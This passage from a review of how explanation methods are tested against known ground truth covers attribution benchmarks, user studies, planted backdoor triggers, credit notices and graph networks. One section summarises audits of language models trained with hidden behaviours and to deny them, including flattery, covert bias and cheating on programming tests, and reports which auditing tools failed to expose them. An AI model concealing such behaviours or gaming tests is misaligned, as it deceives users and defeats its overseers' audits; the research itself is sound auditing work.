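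Tung and colleagues treat the low scores as failures of the baseline, and suggest that the detectors rely on artefacts other than names or that the changes were too weak. Either is possible, but renaming tests the detector directly, while the overlap tests only whether its explanation looks right. For SVulD, the result is good evidence that variable names often affect the answer. For LineVul, it leaves open whether the detector relies on some other artefact or the attention weights misrepresent what the detector uses.

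They also retrained three code models to ignore the lines that their tool had found irrelevant, by inserting such lines as code that never runs. Detection improved most on unfamiliar datasets. One model's F1 score rose from 0.28 to 0.38 on PrimeVul, but only from 0.39 to 0.41 on BigVul, which supplied the training data. One would expect this if the original models had relied on artefacts of BigVul. The evidence is indirect, though, because retraining produces a different model, which may perform better for other reasons.

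Other evidence suggests that such artefacts are common. Warnecke and colleagues had already found a detector that gave high scores to semicolons and brackets. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) report that transformer-based detectors do well only when the training and test code come from the same software project, and that explanations of these detectors point to irrelevant code. They attribute both problems to spurious correlations and propose a way to measure the effect. When a detector probably relies on such correlations, a faithful explanation should overlap little with the vulnerable lines.

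### Explanations that language models write

A language model's explanation of a security decision can be convincing without describing how the model reached that decision. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested a way to tie the explanation to the decision. Six language models examined 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. In one setting, the model labeled each program directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, and a fixed formula turned the list into a label.

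Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The formula multiplies each claim's category weight by a number that depends on its severity, then adds up the results. For example, a claim that the program arranges to restart itself has a weight of 2.0. At severity 4, the multiplier is 1.25, so the claim adds 2.5. A network address at severity 3 adds 1.0, and a sign of harmlessness at severity 3 subtracts 1.5. A program with these three claims scores 2.0, which is suspicious under the threshold Choi set for the model Qwen3.5 but benign under the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

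Anyone with the stored claims can trace and repeat this calculation. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored labels, including those from two models that were no longer available. The claims are therefore a faithful account of the last step, from claims to label, but they don't explain why the model wrote them. For example, a model that recognised a program's publisher could still produce a list of claims about suspicious functions. Choi did not check whether the claims were true.

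A fixed formula does not make the whole process repeatable either. When Choi ran three of the models ten times on the same evidence, between 50% and 86% of programs got the same label every time, depending on the model and the type of program. Traceable labels were also less accurate than direct labels for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

The dataset also has a shortcut, because processor type partly predicts whether a program is malicious. Malware made up 88% of the Windows programs for 32-bit processors and 14% of those for 64-bit processors. A simple classifier given only the processor type reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on Windows programs and 84% on Linux programs. The language models were not trained on this dataset, so they could not have learned its proportions from it. But a high score on such data is weak evidence that a model based its answers on what the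 programs do.

Choi learned more about what the models used by removing the fields that a set of fixed rules treats as warning signs. This lowered the share of malicious programs that raised an alert by 29 points when the models had to write claims first and by 10 points when they gave labels directly. The decisions therefore depended on those fields in both settings, but much more in the first.

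## Finding a planted feature without being told what it is

In most of the tests so far, the scorer knew which part of the input to check, but an engineer who has just received a trained model does not know this and may not even suspect a fault. A few experiments put people, and more recently AI agents, in the engineer's position by giving them explanations to read without telling them what was planted.

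### Would people reject a faulty model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds, though it may have used the animals too.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two reference maps, using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. The first reference puts all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second reference is the method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against it, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The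 researchers conclude that the maps identify the shortcut, but the second comparison is weak evidence for this because it compares each method largely with itself.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

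| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights and a model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. For these two and the model trained on wrong labels, they relied mostly on the predictions, not the maps. The maps matter much more for a network that recognises backgrounds, because it can still name the right animal and its predictions may not reveal the problem. Most testers noticed that the maps for the background model didn't highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model.

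### An artefact that nobody mentioned

Everyone in that study saw maps, so it cannot show how they would have rated the same models without them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group and varied what people knew. They planted one of three artefacts (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They classed a model as faulty if adding the artefact moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

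The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible artefacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for concepts, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
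|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, meaning people doubted the model but did not reject it. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about the sound model.

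Understanding an explanation better may not help much either. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Explicitly showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations but raised perceived bias by only 0.22.

#### False alarms on sound models

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely the maps from four methods resembled a map that highlights only the tag, both for faulty models, which rely on the tag, and for sound models, which do not. All the test images contained the tag.

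| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods score nearly as high for sound models as for faulty ones, and the gradient scores even higher for sound models. A user who saw the tag highlighted there would therefore learn very little about whether the model relied on it. The scores for faulty models alone would suggest that all four methods find the tag and that Guided Backpropagation is the best at it.

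SSIM probably inflates all of these scores, because it is at its maximum wherever both maps are blank. A map that highlights only a small tag is blank almost everywhere, so an entirely blank map would also score well against it. Comparing the scores for faulty and sound models is more informative than looking at either score alone.

Blur was harder to find, with scores between 0.13 and 0.35 for faulty models. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for one blur model on what appears to be the same measure, so the size of this gap is uncertain.)

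Another measure compares the maps that sound and faulty models produce for ordinary images without the artefact, which may be all that an engineer has. If the maps are very similar, they give no sign of the fault. On hand X-rays with the tag as the artefact, three of the four methods had low similarity, between 0.35 and 0.39, yet Adebayo and colleagues report that the methods did not reveal the fault. Low similarity alone does not show that a method reveals a fault, because gradient maps are noisy and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much. An engineer would also need a sound copy of the model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown artefacts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation.

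*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) also compared normal models with abnormal ones. The visualisations it tested revealed starkly abnormal models but missed subtler ones, and often failed to identify the images that contained the artefact.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it only scores concepts the user thinks to test. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the scores of sound and faulty models. TCAV detected the tag only when they tested for it.

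### Highlighting a trigger and discovering one

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoor triggers in a ResNet-50. Four were patches, such as a smiley that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network output "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the ordinary objects 31 to 43% of the time.

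Casper and colleagues asked two questions about these triggers. One was whether attribution methods highlight a trigger already in the image. They ran 16 methods on 100 images with patches and correlated each attribution map with the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, though five other methods, including LIME and the plain saliency map, beat it modestly on average.

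The scoring may have disadvantaged some methods. The maps could contain scores from −1 to 1, so positive and negative scores inside the patch would offset each other in the correlation. The saliency map, which takes absolute values, was the only gradient-based method to beat the edge detector on average.

The other question was whether people can discover a trigger without an image that contains it. Attribution methods cannot help, because they cannot score a fork that isn't in the picture. Casper and colleagues instead tested nine tools that synthesise features. A typical tool starts with a random patch, pastes it into photographs, and adjusts it until the network classifies the photographs as "cicada". If the patch ends up looking like a fork, a person may be able to guess the trigger. SNAFUE, one of their own tools, then searches about 265,000 real image patches for ones to which the network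 responds similarly.

The study had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the results of one tool, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. The group with all nine did slightly but not significantly better. No tool worked for the style triggers.

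Casper and colleagues write that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods. Synthesis tools can attempt a task that attribution methods cannot, but the two results are not directly comparable. The attribution score is a correlation between pixels, while the synthesis score is the share of correct answers, and participants never saw the attribution maps. The search was also only partly blind. The tools were given the class that the trigger made the network wrongly predict, and participants chose from eight options that always included the correct trigger. An engineer searching this network for an unknown trigger would have a thousand classes to check and no list of options.

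A follow-up competition came closer to a real search by challenging entrants to find four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Five entries found at least one trigger, and two of those found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One of the two also beat the 49% record on the original triggers. The other, TextCAVs, adapts TCAV so that a user can test a concept by typing its name. It looks for concepts that affect the backdoored network more than a clean one, so its success depended partly on having a clean network. The style triggers remained hard to find.

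### Why a good score may not help in a search

A benchmark usually supplies an image that contains the planted feature. In the 2023 experiment, a patch trigger appeared in roughly one in 3,000 training images and in none of the ordinary test images. Even with a perfect attribution method, an engineer who looked at maps for 100 random training images would have only about a 3% chance of seeing the smiley patch.

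Even with the right image, the engineer has to decide which highlighted feature is a problem. As an invented example, suppose that one model in ten relies on a hospital tag, and that a method highlights the tag in 90% of those models and 60% of the others. Out of 100 models, it would highlight the tag in 9 that rely on it and 54 that do not. The method would score 90% on a benchmark that tested only faulty models, but an engineer who saw the tag highlighted and concluded that the model relied on it would be right only one time in seven.

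Knowing where a feature is may also not be enough to identify it. If a network relies on a blurred background, a faithful map may highlight the background, but the engineer still has to work out whether the blur, the colour or some object there matters. Someone who already suspects the blur can sharpen the image and see whether the answer changes. This is one reason a warning can make the same explanation more useful.

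### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, then challenge people or AI agents to identify the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored.

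Human teams cannot repeat the search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows how often it succeeded when it also had other tools.

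| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
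| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the tools was an input attribution method, so the benchmark did not test whether attribution works better than simple questioning. Lee and colleagues had tested attribution on a language model with a planted word, but they knew the word. An auditor would first have to find a prompt that produces the behaviour, because an attribution method can only explain an answer the model has given.

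The most successful tools prompted the model in more elaborate ways. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. When the second AI model made this model write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. No tool that reads or changes the model's activations helped find this behaviour.

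The five activation tools did help on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received a mild form of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Ordinary chat revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two of the prompting tools found the same bias in 15 runs. On models with stronger training against confessing, the activation tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

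Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can give the agent the right evidence without helping it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. When steered towards honesty, models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. Many testers in the 2020 study had similarly noticed a strange map without rejecting the model. A stronger agent might use the tools better.

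#### How the behaviour was planted matters

Text completion did best on models trained on documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6%. This is probably because it prompts a model to continue plain text, which can bring out material from those documents. Text completion helped much less with models trained on example conversations. On the hardest of those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

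*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the planted behaviour into the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of such a model's realism correlate with how easy the model is to audit, but does not show that one causes the other.

Newer tools try to avoid searching for the right prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it, but the paper does not compare the method with other auditing methods. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved a tool that describes activations in words and tested whether it could reveal, for example,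 that a hint had misled a model. They found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

#### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary language models and tested its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. Renaming the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` reduced the errors to one in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of them.

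They then gave another AI model, Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a natural-language autoencoder, the type of tool that Bazzani and Mossing improved. Its predictions were no better with any of the three than from reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. The study did not test input attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes making such tools useful to AI investigators as an open challenge.

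Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave unusual traces. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. In the programming example, the cause was visible in the prompt, but it was hard to tell that it mattered. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

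This test gives the investigator a possible cause to judge, so it does not measure whether a tool can suggest one that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues looked for evidence of this ability in four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

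## Limits of ground-truth tests when the true explanation is unknown

A bank that explains its loan model with SHAP has no planted feature to check SHAP's scores against. It may have chosen SHAP because it did well on a benchmark with watermarks or cartoon birds. But even if SHAP calculated every feature's contribution to the model's output perfectly, the bank might want to know something that contributions don't show.

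### A correct score may not answer the user's question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two questions about how a model behaves close to one input, which people often try to answer with attribution scores. A rejected applicant wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. An engineer who suspects that a model uses a watermark wants to know whether small changes to the watermark's pixels affect the output at all.

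Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the output at the baseline (or the average output, if the baseline is a whole dataset). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

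With a single feature, completeness determines the score. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, it must be $f(1) - f(0)$. The table shows three invented piecewise linear models, each of which keeps the same slope past 1 that it had just before 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score at 1 | Effect of raising the input above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
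| $g$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $h$ | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | Output falls |

Models $f$ and $g$ have the same score but respond in opposite ways. Models $g$ and $h$ are identical from 0.8 upwards but have different scores, and the zero for $h$ does not mean that it ignores the feature. Linearity extends the problem to larger models. If we add $g$ to any functions of other features, the score for this feature is still 1.

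Bilodeau and colleagues' general theorem proves that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, provided two conditions hold. First, the class of possible models must include models that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and continue elsewhere as simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Second, part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

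Suppose a user sees only the score and has to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that rise in a given way near the input, and $p_{\text{down}}$ the same for models that fall in a given way. Then

$$p_{\text{up}} + p_{\text{down}} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

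This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may never look like $g$. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods describe it exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at how often scores are misleading on average. One of their families of models includes $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1. If the baseline is $-0.8$ or $0.8$ with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. At $a = 1$ the score is $-0.64$, although raising the input would raise the output. The score and slope have opposite signs for about 31% of models. The published range for the whole family is 25% to 50%, but the stated condition on the baseline seems too weak. A baseline fixed at 0.9 satisfies it, and the signs would then disagree only about 1% of the time.

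They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find out how a network responded to a feature, they changed the feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these responses little better than chance in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, perhaps partly because the features were single pixels, which have little effect on their own. The comparison favours methods that measure local slopes, but those methods also suit the two questions that the users are asking.

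Integrated Gradients would score perfectly on $f$, $g$ and $h$ in a benchmark that defines importance as contribution relative to the baseline, but a loan applicant would still not know whether to raise or lower the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well the treatment worked. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not justify this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

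Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them doesn't help with these questions. Sarpong and Commey misstate the result as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model near the input. To test whether increasing one feature changes the output, a tester can set that feature to $n$ random values between its current value and $\delta$ above it, and compare the outputs. If the feature has no effect on the output, this test never gives a false positive.

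How often it detects a real response depends on how suddenly the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, and its slope never exceeds $L$. It must then differ from its original value over a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point. If the point is not near the edge of the range, each query has a chance of at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing there, so the test succeeds with probability at least

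$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries raise the chance to 92%. At the edge, only one side counts, so the tester needs eleven queries for a chance above 90%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for the same 1% change in output. The calculation also requires an upper limit on the slope, and the limits anyone can prove for a large network are usually too high to be useful.

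Direct queries work best when the tester already suspects a particular feature. The PDF detectors had only 135 features, so a tester could check each one without an attribution method. One of the Android detectors read up to about 530,000 instructions, too many to test in every combination. An attribution method can still suggest which ones to test. A false positive then only wastes some queries, but a feature that the method misses may never be tested.

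### Exact measures of faithfulness can disagree

A single number per feature cannot describe how features act together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ illustrates this kind of problem. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero, but two scores cannot each equal 1 and also add up to 1. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead. In this example, a single score of 1 for the pair would be correct.

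With separate scores, a tester has to decide which removals the scores should predict. Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which this decision determines the winner. A model has four features, each either present or absent, and its outputs include these:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
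| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

They compare explanations using three existing measures. Infidelity, in this example, removes one feature at a time and averages the squared difference between the fall in output and the feature's score. Sufficiency keeps only the two highest-scored features and measures how far the output falls. Comprehensiveness removes those two features and again measures the fall.

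| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation B, for instance, ranks features 2 and 3 highest. Keeping only those two lowers the output by 13, to 7, while removing them, which leaves features 1 and 4, lowers it by 15, to 5. B's scores differ from the effects of removing each feature alone by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is $(100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5$.

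Each measure ranks a different explanation first. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but ranks last on the other two measures. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three features are present, but features 1 and 2 alone produce almost no output. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

None of these figures contains any measurement error, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims and that a list of scores does not specify which of these claims is meant. The scores could mean that removing a feature changes the output by the amount of its score, that the top features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. They rewrite eight earlier measures in a common form that makes explicit which altered inputs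 each measure compares, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the results are combined.

### How far a credit notice can settle the choice

In their view, the purpose of an explanation can justify some of these choices. They test this on the notices US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

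Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, computes each factor's Shapley value, and lists the factors with the largest values.

The main reason given in a credit notice can depend on the reference profile the applicant is compared with. In an invented example, each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.06 to an applicant's risk score, and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.5. An applicant uses 60% of their credit and has five inquiries. If the reference is someone just above the approval threshold, who uses 55% and has one inquiry, credit use contributes 0.3 and inquiries contribute 2.0, so inquiries are the main reason. If the reference is an excellent applicant, who uses 10% and has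 no inquiries, the contributions are 3.0 and 2.5, so credit use becomes the main reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. A notice should explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where they fell short. One of the regulation's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

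The purpose of the notice is less helpful when factors interact. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Late payments and inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

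Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but cause errors in others. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, as with $\min(1, a + b)$, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so the notice would list neither.

The case study therefore rules out some criteria without selecting one. Shanklin and colleagues discuss only which altered inputs to compare and leave the other two choices for future work. Their analysis still implies that lenders and auditors should agree on a criterion before they compare explanation methods, because otherwise a lender could pick the one that favours the notices it would prefer to send.

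### When the intended answer is not the model's answer

A benchmark can use the right criterion and still compare explanations with the wrong answer. Researchers have studied this problem closely for graph networks, which classify a graph or one of its nodes by passing information along the edges. Many benchmarks for these networks plant small patterns, such as a five-node "house", in a random graph and use them to set the labels. A correct explanation is supposed to highlight the house.

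Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a network may not need the planted pattern or may not have learned it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they identified. Some invented cases show how each can arise:

- **The evidence is redundant.** A network predicts how many contacts separate a person from the nearest infection. If two of the person's neighbours are infected, either one explains the answer, but the benchmark may accept only one of them.
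- **The network answers by default.** Every graph contains a house or a ring, and the network looks only for houses. It answers "ring" when it finds none, so an explanation that doesn't highlight the ring is correct.
- **The network is too weak or has the wrong design.** A network with two layers passes information at most two steps, so it cannot check whether eight nodes form a closed ring.
- **A trivial rule finds the answer.** If the planted pattern always surrounds the node in question, highlighting the nearest nodes gets a high score without using the network.

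The last pitfall has affected real benchmarks. *GraphFramEx*, a comparison of explanation methods for graph networks, found that personalized PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks, but gradient-based methods did better on tasks with more complex graphs. Personalized PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk from a chosen node visits them. It uses only the graph, so, like the edge detectors in image benchmarks, it cannot explain what a network has learned.

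A network may also need only part of the pattern. If three of the house's five nodes are enough to predict the label, an explanation that highlights only those three could be more accurate than one that highlights all five. The same can happen with backdoor triggers that a network has only partly learned. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the way researchers generate synthetic data as a common pitfall, along with the metrics and the presentation of the explanations.

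*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explanation methods in two ways on three datasets with known patterns. One ranking measured agreement with the pattern, and the other used the network's responses to test whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient for the prediction. The two rankings correlated strongly, which suggests that the networks did largely rely on the intended patterns in those datasets. The correlation is weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that the response-based ranking can substitute for ground truth on other datasets, where a network may rely on something nobody intended.

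The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three alternative tasks, based on infections, communities and evidence that counts against a class. A carefully designed task makes these problems less likely, but the tester still has to check what each trained network uses. Random relabelling can show that a network uses the planted pattern, but not that it uses the whole pattern.

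### From a benchmark to an ordinary model

Yang and Kim defend simple benchmarks by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. If they are right, failing such a test is much more informative than passing it.

Failing an easy test is strong evidence against an attribution method only if reliable methods almost never fail it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of methods are reliable for the model that a bank wants to explain. Reliable methods pass the test 95% of the time, and unreliable ones pass it 60% of the time because a conspicuous object is easy to find. Passing then raises the chance that a method is reliable from 30% to only 40%, while failing lowers it to 5%. If reliable methods passed only 70% of the time, failing would lower the chance only to 24%.

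A good method can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the bank's model. The scoring may be faulty, as it was for LIME on backdoor triggers, or the test may define importance in a way that doesn't suit the method. A test that looks easy to a person may also be unusually hard for a method, as the handwritten switch was for Integrated Gradients.

A failure is most likely to recur in a new model when its cause is known and also present in that model. SHAP's empty explanations, for example, occurred because the altered copies all received the same label. An engineer can check any classifier for this without a benchmark by counting how many copies change class. If the cause is unknown, a low score is a reason to investigate a method before using it, but does not prove that the method will fail.

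Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one because real models can differ from the test in many ways. Gradient times input easily found planted words in one text model, but not when the words' effect depended on context. The activation tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped with planted behaviours but not with ones that arose on their own.

Recent results show limited agreement between benchmarks' rankings of attribution methods. The rankings should agree if benchmarks measured a general quality of the methods. Nishankar and colleagues found only weak agreement between rankings on different networks, even with the same images and scoring.

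The choice of score can matter even more. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on bird silhouettes and on a table of numbers. Ranking the methods by their average SIM on each dataset gives a rank correlation of about 0.67, which suggests fair agreement. Ranking the silhouette results by AUC instead gives a correlation of −1 with the table, an exact reversal. Neither figure is precise, because there are only five methods and some of them differ very little. But a reader who saw only one figure would draw the wrong conclusion about whether rankings carry over between datasets.

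Separately published benchmarks are even harder to compare, because they usually differ in data, model, definition of importance and scoring. Integrated Gradients ranked first on PDF files and last on intrusion alerts, and the published results don't show which of these differences was responsible. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions, including the baseline, that every study using attribution scores should report. Readers could then at least check whether a benchmark tested a method in the form they plan to use.

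A tester can avoid many of these differences by planting a feature in the bank's own data and training a second model of the same design. This is a much closer test of the method, but the second model's explanations may not apply to the first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

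For example, suppose a bank's data contain two nearly identical measures of income. One training run produces a model that relies on the first measure, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must differ between the models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that ties the two measures is incomplete. Averaging the scores over many trained models, as *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes, gives the two measures equal credit and makes the result more stable. But the average describes the whole set of models, and a rejected applicant needs to know which measure the model that made the decision used.
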